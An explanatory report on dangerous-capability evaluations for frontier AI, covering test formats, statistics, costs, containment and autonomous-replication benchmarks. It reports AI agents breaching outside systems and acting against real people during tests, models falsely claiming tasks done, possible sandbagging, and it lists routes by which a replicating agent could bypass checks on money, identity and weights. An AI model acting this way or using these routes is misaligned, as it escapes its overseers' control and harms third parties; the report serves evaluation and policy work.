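# Dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier AI models that are cheap to run and informative to regulators

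## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what makes one useful to a regulator?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers run these tests mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable available at the time. Government institutes and independent testing organisations also run them, often in the last weeks before a release.

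AI models need testing because their abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than being written in by hand. Some abilities appear unexpectedly, and developers learn what a model can do largely by trying it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that companies and governments now base release decisions partly on test results (Bengio et al., 2026). Thorough testing is slow and requires scarce specialists, so it matters which cheaper tests still give regulators results they can act on.

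### Ability, tendency and safeguards

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing that ability on a particular occasion. A model that declines to answer a question about toxins performs badly on that question but may still be competent to answer it.

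Capability tests measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do, which the field calls its propensity. The term "safety eval" can mislead, because Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves it for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and excludes tests of specific capabilities. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and other protections hold up. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, places capability tests before these protections are added and safeguard tests afterwards. A regulator learns very little about a model's abilities from a report that it refused nearly every harmful request, because the refusals are evidence about its safeguards.

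It still makes sense to test for ability first, because a model that cannot do something will not do it under any instruction. A convincing finding of inability would therefore rule out that particular harm. Such findings are becoming harder to obtain, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that whether a model would use a dangerous ability now matters as much as whether it has one.

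### Which abilities evaluators test

Four kinds of ability come up most often:

- **Autonomous replication and resource acquisition.** A model that could obtain money and computers, copy itself elsewhere and keep itself running might move beyond the point where its developer could switch it off.
- **Help with biological and chemical weapons.** Expertise is one of the things that has kept such weapons out of most people's hands, and a model might supply it to a novice.
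- **Cyber offence.** A model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself lets attackers work faster and against more targets than their own skills would allow.
- **Automated AI research.** Models that speed up the making of better models could push abilities ahead faster than human evaluators can follow.

The first and last of these concern what a model might do with little or no human direction, and the evidence on them is thinner. Weapons and hacking have become pressing concerns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, reports that several developers' own evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from biological misuse, and that some developers say the same of cyberattacks.

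### The formats, from cheapest to costliest

The cheapest format is a set of questions. Some sets are multiple choice, which a computer can mark at once. Others require open answers, which a second language model marks against a rubric written by experts. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes checking these automatic markers against human experts' scores. It also warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, since answering test questions does not much resemble the way people use a model.

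Agent tasks cost more to build. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and give it a job to finish on a computer. In cyber testing, a common agent task is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent has to find text hidden in a target system. A computer can grade the attempt by checking whether the agent produced the text.

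In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as a malicious user might. They may follow a fixed scenario, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. This gives deeper insight but narrower coverage, because the institute usually tests each scenario only once.

Uplift studies are the most demanding format. Researchers split volunteers into two groups and set both the same task, giving one group the model and the other only existing tools such as web search. The difference in the groups' success is the model's contribution. No other format measures that difference directly, but uplift studies are too slow to run for every ability of concern.

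The AI Security Institute arranges these methods in tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, the institute moves to a standard tier with hand-crafted prompting and some expert probing, which takes another week or two. If necessary, it then moves to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. The institute considers how far lower-tier results can stand in for higher-tier ones a key open question, and much of the case for cheap testing depends on the answer.

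### One agent task, from prompt to score

Here is an invented, deliberately harmless example of an agent task. The evaluator sets up an isolated computer with twelve monthly sales files from a fictional chain of shops and a short program that should add them up but crashes. The evaluator then prompts the model to find the shop with the highest sales for the year and write that shop's name and total in an answer file.

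The scaffold sends the model this prompt and a description of its tools, which let it run commands and edit files. The model replies with a command to list the folder, and the scaffold runs it and sends back the output. The model then runs the broken program, gets an error message, opens the file for March, finds dates in a different order from the other months, corrects the program and runs it again. After perhaps twenty exchanges, it writes the answer file and stops, or it reaches the step limit the evaluator set beforehand. A scoring script compares the file with the correct answer, which was never on that computer, and records a 1 or a 0.

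One attempt at a task is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the model succeeds in three of ten attempts, a success rate of 30%. A user with five tries needs only one of them to work, and if each try independently has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Evaluators call this second kind of score pass@k, here with k equal to five. A summary that gives one of these scores without saying which is of little use, because the two can differ this much for the same model on the same task.

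Evaluators often time skilled people on the task to gauge how hard it is for humans, and give models partial credit for milestones, such as finding the faulty file, so that a failed attempt still gives some indication of how close the model came to succeeding.

### From a score to a claim about danger

A score on a test about sales files or laboratory questions can be linked to harm only through a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm, by what steps, and where a model's help would make the difference. Bottlenecks are a central idea in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If experts believe that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, a useful test measures whether the model can supply those skills.

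Evaluators cannot safely test the harm itself, so they use a proxy, an easily measured task that stands in for the dangerous ability. For example, they might test a benign laboratory procedure in place of a dangerous one. The developer also sets a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold the Forum describes is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A test cannot measure a threshold worded this way until someone defines which results would count as crossing it, and the AI Security Institute says it aims to do this beforehand.

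Results can also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws in one class. With a better scaffold from another team, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

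If the threat model is right that an attack requires a certain skill, a low score on a test of that skill can support the claim that the danger is absent, which makes it a rule-out result. A high score leaves the matter open and calls for a harder test, because the model may still lack other things the attack needs. Cheap proxies are attractive because they only have to test something the danger depends on, rather than reproduce the danger itself.

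The Forum says that developers may use a human expert's performance as the threshold. If a novice working with the model falls well below it on key tasks, they count the bottleneck as still in place. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. A model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats, for example, could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. The number of attempts also matters. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 26%.

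### Two premises behind safety arguments

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify two premises that arguments for a model's safety often rest on. The first is that a model that does not show an ability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors, lesser abilities that serve as warning signs, before a model develops a dangerous ability.

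They accept that success on a test establishes a lower bound on what the model can do, at least in the test setting, but deny that failure establishes an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. The Forum's taxonomy, by contrast, describes capability tests as a way to establish an upper bound.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the Forum ties its upper bound to a particular attacker with particular resources. Barnett and Thiergart grant that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if they were better than any likely attacker at eliciting its abilities. Evaluators might do this by using a version of the model that does not refuse, or by training it further on the dangerous task, provided that attackers cannot steal the model and do the same. This seems achievable against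 amateurs but is doubtful against a state's intelligence services, and Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations in practice fell short. Two years later, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues similarly wrote that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability.

The first premise is even weaker for a model acting on its own, because what a human attacker could get out of the model is no longer the relevant limit. The model might use abilities that evaluators never found, or perform below its real ability during the test. A rule-out result is best read as applying to a particular kind of user, with particular tools, at a particular date.

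The second premise fails if the gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability is shorter than the gap between tests, because the warning then comes too late. The two might also arrive together if a single advance in training produces both. Testing in tiers depends on a similar premise, since a light test is useful as an alarm only if a worrying model already gets unusual results on it.

### What "informative" means to a regulator

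A result is informative to a regulator if it could change a decision and arrives in time to do so, and if officials can compare it across developers and have someone check it. An accurate score may still fail to meet one or more of these conditions.

Whether a result could change a decision depends mostly on work done before the test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as triggers for additional scrutiny and safeguards. A test with no such trigger tends to produce a result that nobody uses, and so does a test that every current model passes. The decision can be as small as whether to send a model on for fuller testing, and a cheap test can be useful just by getting that right. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they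 tested, and what evidence connects the two.

Results are hard to compare because, as the Forum concedes, developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently. In the invented sales task, the same model could score either 30% or 83%. For this reason, Casper and colleagues want evaluation reports to document the system version, test environment, task, elicitation, success criteria and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to risk.

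To check a result, an outsider needs more than the published score. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that more of each would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but would take staff time and increase the risk of leaks. Evaluators often have very little time. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also need lasting access to the same version of a model. Without it, nobody can repeat the test, and a developer could report only the runs that suit it. Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, but in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports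 continuing doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

The need for timely results conflicts with the other requirements. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. A light test that takes days can inform a release decision when a study of several weeks would finish too late. For some harms, even testing just before release is late, since the company may already have been using the model internally, and a model able to copy itself to outside computers would not need a public launch to do so. Results also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that techniques for drawing out a model's abilities often improve rapidly after its release, and that developers may treat an assessment as valid only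 for a limited period and say in advance when they will repeat it.

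## What does it cost to run these evaluations?

One pass through a test can cost anywhere from a few cents to many thousands of dollars. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated in *The Price of Progress* (2026) that GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about eight cents to run on a typical good-value model. They also cite OpenAI's run of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which cost about $3,000 per task.

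Besides computing, these evaluations require people to write the tasks, attempt them for comparison with the model, supervise the model and read what it did. The developer may also have to delay releasing a finished product while the evaluations run. Some of these costs are one-time, and others recur with every new model.

| Part of the cost | When it falls due |
|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | Once, until models outgrow the tasks |
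| Timing skilled people on the tasks | Once for each task |
| Volunteers for an uplift study | For every model |
| Expert red-teamers | For every model |
| Computing | For every model, and again for every repeat |
| Elicitation | For every model |
| Secure test environment | Once to build, then constant upkeep |
| Staff to run tests and read transcripts | For every model |
| Delay to release | For every model |

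### Tasks and people

Much of the cost of a good test comes from building it. In November 2024, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) said that building its test suites had taken "thousands of hours" of staff time. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes this work as defining tasks that reflect real expertise, scoring them reliably, and checking that the results support the claims people make from them. Existing tools can shorten the programming, but someone who knows laboratory work or network security still has to judge whether a task measures the right thing.

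Sharing tasks spreads this cost over many models, because evaluators can reuse them instead of writing their own. The funder Open Philanthropy notes that the British and American government institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release using three existing sets of tasks: LAB-Bench, Cybench and task families from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

The saving lasts only while models still fail some of the tasks. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that frontier models scored so highly on routine hacking tests that evaluators could no longer measure their abilities properly. Harder replacements can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that required models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software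 flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

Human comparison groups are expensive too. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord reads a rate of about $120 an hour for a skilled software engineer from one of METR's charts. At that rate, timing one engineer on an eight-hour task costs about $960, and a fair comparison needs several engineers. But evaluators can reuse those timings for every later model.

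Researchers running an uplift study must recruit new volunteers for each model. Results from the last model do not show how much the next one would help, and volunteers who have done the task once are no longer novices at it. A study of practical biology also needs laboratory space and supervision. Developers and institutes rarely publish the full cost of an evaluation, and totals for uplift studies are especially hard to find.

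Staff time also grows with the number of runs, because someone, or another model under supervision, has to read the transcripts to find out whether the model itself caused a failure. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a paper by AISI researchers, points out that a pass rate doesn't show how the model got its result, and that agent tests depend on so much other software that bugs can easily occur.

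### Computing, elicitation and repeats

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt. In early 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular examined what happens to scores on hacking tasks when that cap goes up. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used:

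success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the token budget adds about b percentage points to the success rate, so the number of tokens needed rises quickly as the success rate increases. If, hypothetically, each doubling added five points, raising the success rate from 20% to 40% would take four doublings, or sixteen times as many tokens.

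A low budget cap makes a test cheap, but it also makes a dangerous model look weaker than it is. In a July 2026 briefing, AISI warned that the gap between a model's scores at a fixed budget and at a higher one can widen as models improve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

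In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why this has become a bigger problem. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably stopped improving once the computing they used on a task reached roughly the most they had used on any one task in training. An evaluator could therefore raise the budget until the score levelled off. Tillman argues that some newer models keep improving far beyond that point, though perhaps only in certain domains. An evaluator testing such a model may run out of money before the score levels off, and can then report only how the model performed at a given budget.

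Repeating each task multiplies the cost again. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) varied the instructions, time limit, underlying model and other features of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, across more than 18,000 runs. About 54% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of an identical set-up, so running each task only once mostly measures chance.

Evaluators can calculate how many repeats a rule-out result needs. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 26%. Lowering that ceiling to 5% takes 59 straight failures, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At $10 an attempt, that comes to $590 or $2,990 for a single task. The real cost could be higher, since a model that never finds the answer may keep going until its budget runs out.

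A whole test can be priced in the same way. The following is an illustration made by multiplying published figures, and nobody has reported it as an actual bill. Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, repeats many of its benchmark runs 8 to 16 times, according to Gundlach and colleagues. With AISI's average of $10 an attempt:

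- 40 tasks × 8 attempts × $10 = $3,200
- 40 tasks × 16 attempts × $10 = $6,400

If every attempt cost $60, the top of AISI's range, the larger figure would be $38,400. The three inputs come from different tests, so the estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude. One hacking test on one model probably costs thousands of dollars, or at most tens of thousands. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but it is a serious expense for a university group, particularly one comparing ten models.

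Evaluators can save some of this money by running more attempts on some tasks than on others. Most tests try every task the same number of times, even when the result is clear early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistics behind it, a hierarchical Bayesian model that updates its estimates as results come in and can return to any task later. The savings are likely to be smallest where officials want assurance that a success is rare, because that requires many failed attempts however the evaluator schedules them.

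### Why AI gets cheaper and testing the newest model does not

Gundlach and colleagues put numbers on two price trends that seem to contradict each other. They took records of the tokens that models used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repair tasks. They multiplied those tokens by the lowest prices on offer at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

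log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. Because the equation holds the score fixed, β₂ measures how the price of the same performance changes each year. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of about 5.3 (e^1.67) each year.

That estimate is for GPQA-Diamond and counts only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Prices fell about 11.7-fold a year for the mathematics contest and about 4.7-fold for software repair. The overall estimate is a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The software figure rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so those data are compatible with no fall at all. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band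 of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

The other trend is that the price of running the best-scoring model at each date on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends hold because the best model keeps changing. A given amount of computing gets cheaper, but each new record takes a larger model that reasons for longer. If computing became ten times cheaper but the next record needed a hundred times as much of it, the new best model would cost ten times as much to run as the previous one.

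Testing the newest models is getting more expensive, and evaluators cannot wait a year for the price to drop because the release decision is due now. If the rise of 3 to 18 times a year also applied to hacking tests, the illustrative $6,400 cost would grow to between about $19,000 and $115,000 a year later. This is a rough extrapolation from other benchmarks, and the price data end in November 2025. Retesting for an ability that frontier models already had last year costs far less, because the cheapest model at that level costs far less to run. A regulator could therefore check smaller developers against an established danger level for relatively little money.

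That first test may still be worth paying for. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that evaluating new abilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. But Cottier also argued that once an ability exists at the frontier, its price soon collapses and many more people can use it, so an expensive early test gives governments warning before that happens.

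Cottier estimated that the price of using a given AI ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think the true rate is near the bottom of that range, partly because they count all the tokens a model uses, and newer models use many more of them. A year later, an ability that costs $1,000 to use today would cost $100 to $200 on Gundlach's estimate and about $1 to $111 on Cottier's. On either estimate, a test with spending capped at what a criminal can afford today understates what the same criminal could buy next year.

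Evaluating closed frontier models may give only a few months' warning before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have similar capabilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The warning is worth the cost of the evaluations only if someone uses the time to prepare.

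### Agents against human wages

A related dispute is whether agents are getting more expensive relative to the people they might replace. This matters here because an attacker also chooses between agents and people. Both sides use METR's measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

In December 2025 Ord calculated models' hourly costs by dividing the money spent by the time horizon on METR's chart. The models' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. The rates rose steeply as models neared the limit of their ability. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, almost three times the human rate. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs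 were rising exponentially. However, the sample was small, and METR apparently estimated the prices for the OpenAI models from an older model, which Ord thought might have made them several times too high.

A later analysis of METR's data reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the computing cost of successful attempts at tasks close to each model's time horizon with the cost of having a person do the same tasks. For current frontier models, the computing cost is about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubles about every three months.

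Ord's figure reflects the per-task budget a model needs to reach a given horizon, so it has to cover the longest and most expensive successes. The later figure is what successful attempts cost in practice. For GPT-5 on tasks of one to two hours, the median success cost $1.29, while reaching a horizon of that length required a budget of more than $10 per task.

The later analysis has the better evidence on whether AI labour is getting more expensive relative to human labour, because it covers more and newer models and uses the tokens recorded for each attempt. It may still understate costs, because models probably succeed most often on cheap tasks. When AI labour costs 3% as much as human labour, price will do little to stop an attacker from misusing a model that has the ability.

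An evaluator's costs look more like Ord's figures. Nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed, so the evaluator has to allow the large budget for every attempt and pay for the failures too. METR also keeps running a model until its performance has clearly levelled off, which sometimes costs many times as much as reaching that level. Ord learned this after asking METR for its total spending, which was a poor guide to what the performance had cost.

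### Time, access and delay

An evaluator with enough money may still not have enough time with the model. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testing groups, and the developer limits how many requests they can send through it. In the Cybench illustration, 16 attempts at each of 40 tasks make 640 runs, each of which may use tens of millions of tokens. A group that hits its usage limit on the second day will not finish those runs.

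Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to outside testing being voluntary. Companies choose whether to grant access, he told Axios, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing this late adds to the pressure on evaluators, because each extra day can delay the release by a day.

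That delay is costly for the developer, though companies do not publish a figure for it. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* counts disruption to deployment among the burdens of an evaluation, along with computing and development effort. It sets three conditions for requiring a particular test: the test must give meaningful information about the risk, no equally effective test may be less burdensome, and the information must be worth the cost. The second condition is the hardest to apply to cheap tests. A two-day automated test is less burdensome than a month of red-teaming, but it can replace the red-teaming only if it is equally effective, and AISI's results on token budgets suggest that for hacking it often will not be.

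### Keeping the model contained

Containment became a much larger expense in 2026. During safety testing in July, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, without human direction. Apollo Research says the problem arose in development long before the final version, so developers need secure test conditions throughout training as well as in the weeks before release.

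Later that month AISI found a problem in its own routine hacking evaluation of seven models. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The internet connection was part of the test environment, so the agents did not break out of it.

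AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before it would restart them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made all three by 1 October and could resume most of its testing:

- **Internet access.** The institute placed tighter controls on it. Staff now have to justify giving an agent access, where they used to grant it by default in this kind of test.
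- **Monitoring.** Evaluators watch runs as they happen. In July, general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after agents had already acted.
- **Test design.** The institute reassessed its tests and the environments they run in. It also promised extra checks that each task has a solution within the rules, because faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that theirs had none.

At the $10 average from AISI's earlier work, those 122 runs would have cost about $1,220 in computing. Several of the institute's teams worked on the repairs, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and most testing could not resume for about two months. Part of that work won't have to be repeated for later tests, but the monitoring has to run every time.

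Containment can also make a test less informative. AISI had connected its agents to the internet because a human attacker would be connected too. An agent without that access may score lower than the same model would if an attacker used it, so a low score may be weaker evidence for ruling out a danger. The institute says it wants finer controls that keep the tests realistic.

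## What do tests of autonomous replication and resource acquisition show?

Autonomous replication would be hard to stop. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but once copies have spread to other people's machines, someone has to find and disable every one. ARC Evals (now METR) argued in 2023 that the damage from a robust enough replicator might be difficult to predict or even to put an upper limit on. The announcement of AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this ability, describes outcomes ranging from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

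*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways autonomous replication might start. A person might release a replicating agent on purpose, as people already release computer worms, or a model might begin copying itself on its own initiative. The second is usually harder for the model, because a proprietary model would first have to copy its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, from its developer's servers and then find hardware powerful enough to run them.

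### Why evaluators test the parts

AISI worked out what a model would need to replicate autonomously by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace an accident back to the failures that must come before it. AISI identified four requirements: obtaining money or computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, getting a working copy running on new computers, and keeping access to those computers while evading human control. It then divided each requirement into parts small enough to test.

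Evaluators test the components of autonomous replication separately partly for safety, because a fully realistic test of the whole ability would mean releasing something that spreads. Officials can also use component scores to see at which step a model fails, which they couldn't learn from a single pass-or-fail result.

In an early test, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), ARC Evals built four agents on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave them twelve tasks, ranging from finding information in a file to further training an open-source model. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. ARC Evals had chosen the tasks so that an agent unable to do almost all of them would probably be unable to replicate, so the poor results are reassuring about those agents.

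ARC Evals concluded only that casual users of those two models, without the means to train them further, were very unlikely to come close to building a replicator. It did not think its agents captured everything the models could do. It also had reason for caution because the launch version of GPT-4 completed three more of the twelve tasks than an earlier version did, even though OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate. Evidently, further training for ordinary product purposes can invalidate a test's conclusion.

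Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) tested the Gemini 1.0 models in four areas, including what it called self-proliferation. On the self-proliferation tasks, it gave partial credit for milestones and estimated how much help from a human expert an agent would need to finish. It found no strong dangerous capabilities in any area but flagged early warning signs. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) objected that such experiments often left out persistence, gave too little weight to practical limits such as money and computing, and did not come in a form that others could rerun on any developer's model.

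METR moved to broader tests. The suite in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) draws on 30 families of tasks, plus seven from a set of AI research problems, and is meant to assess cyberattacks, AI research and replication together. Using one suite for several threat models saves money, but an overall score does not show which barriers to replication remain.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) turns AISI's four requirements into 20 families of agent tasks, with 86 tasks in total, and tests five frontier models on them. (AISI's web pages also give figures of 65 tasks and seven models.) The families include opening an account with a cloud provider, moving model weights off servers with varying levels of security, passing an identity check, copying an agent across a network, and coordinating several machines.

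The tasks run in a sandbox on Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, which automates the runs and scoring. Where possible, simulations stand in for payment processors, cloud providers and the people an agent might ask for money. This removes most of the labour required in ARC Evals' earlier tests, where staff had to supervise the riskier steps and, in one phishing task, intercept the agent's messages and write the victim's replies.

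Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in *RepliBench*, with a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variant of each was counted. These scores don't show that the model succeeds reliably, because pass@10 measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, that chance exceeds 50% once a single attempt has about a 6.7% chance of success.

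That unreliability matters less if the model can retry. If replication took four steps, each with a 6.7% chance of success, a model with one try at each step would complete all four about once in 50,000 runs. With ten tries at each step, it would complete them about once in 16 runs. Some real steps allow retries, but others may not, because a cloud provider that catches one false identity may block the next. Pass@10 is therefore a sensible choice for a rule-out test, which should give the model every chance to succeed, but a poor guide to how often the model would succeed in practice.

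The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely and struggled with the more realistic defences around model weights and with setting up agents that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that the ability could soon emerge. AISI expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check because image generation had improved since it ran the tests.

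Some failures are weak evidence of inability. AISI saw models report a task as finished without having done anything, stop early against instructions, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refuse after noticing that the environment was a simulation. These behaviors lower the score of a model that might have succeeded, as would deliberate sandbagging. These errors matter most when a test is used to rule out a capability, because that conclusion rests entirely on low scores.

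### Does failing a part rule out the whole?

AISI states that, under its model of the threat, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate." This assumes that replication requires all four components, so a model that lacks any one of them can't replicate. AISI also says that having all four doesn't show that a model can replicate.

The logic is sound, so the argument turns on whether each component is really necessary. Several of them have ways round:

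- **Money and identity.** An agent that breaks into someone else's computer does not need to rent one, so it never meets an identity check. In 2025 that check was the most complete failure on RepliBench, and it is irrelevant to a replicator that spreads by hacking.
- **Stealing the weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model. In some of Air and colleagues' runs the agent chose to fetch the weights from Hugging Face, without any suggestion that it should.
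- **Copying the weights at all.** An agent could copy only its scaffold and instructions, and keep paying to use the model through the developer's own service. The developer could still cut it off, but only after noticing.
- **Working alone.** A human accomplice can open the accounts. Black and colleagues themselves note that replication might come sooner with human assistance.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) raises the possibility that a model might train its offspring instead of copying itself. Small language models can reproduce this way and evolve under selection. Hintze judges that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to train a successor, so this possibility does little to weaken the argument for now.

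Evaluators can fix the decomposition by adding the alternatives. A model would then fail the "obtain computing power" component only if it failed at all four ways of getting it: renting it, earning it, being given it and taking it. This test costs more and supports a claim that sounds weaker but is more accurate. Failing an identity check shows only that a model can't rent servers from a provider that checks identities, not that it can't replicate.

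Some components are easier for an agent to avoid than others, though. Whether it buys a machine, steals one or receives one from an accomplice, it still has to get a working copy running there and keep it running. The scaffold-only route requires an easier version of the same thing. Failures on these two components therefore matter most, and AISI found models weakest on them. The 2025 rule-out was thus better founded than the objection about identity checks suggests.

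To rule out a dangerous capability, a test must also show that the model fails the task variant that most resembles the weakest target it could actually reach. Failure to obtain strongly protected weights is reassuring only if the developer protects its own weights that strongly, and many computers on the internet are less secure than the hardest settings in a benchmark.

### From component scores to whole replications

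AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, and that by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto machines and staying there. The 60% is not directly comparable with the earlier "15 of 20 families", because it is an average success rate on part of the suite and the report does not name the models.

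SOCK, also from 2025, tests only copying and persistence. It leaves out earning money and buying computers because these are complex to simulate. The benchmark defines levels from 0 to 5 for both replication and persistence, but its five tasks go no higher than level 2 on either. Testing eight models produced passes in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The paper assigns one random seed to each task, which suggests that each model attempted each task only once.

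Raizada and colleagues also combine the results into one number, the R-score. With the weights they use, the score for a task is:

R = 100 × g × D × V × S × I × e^(−P)

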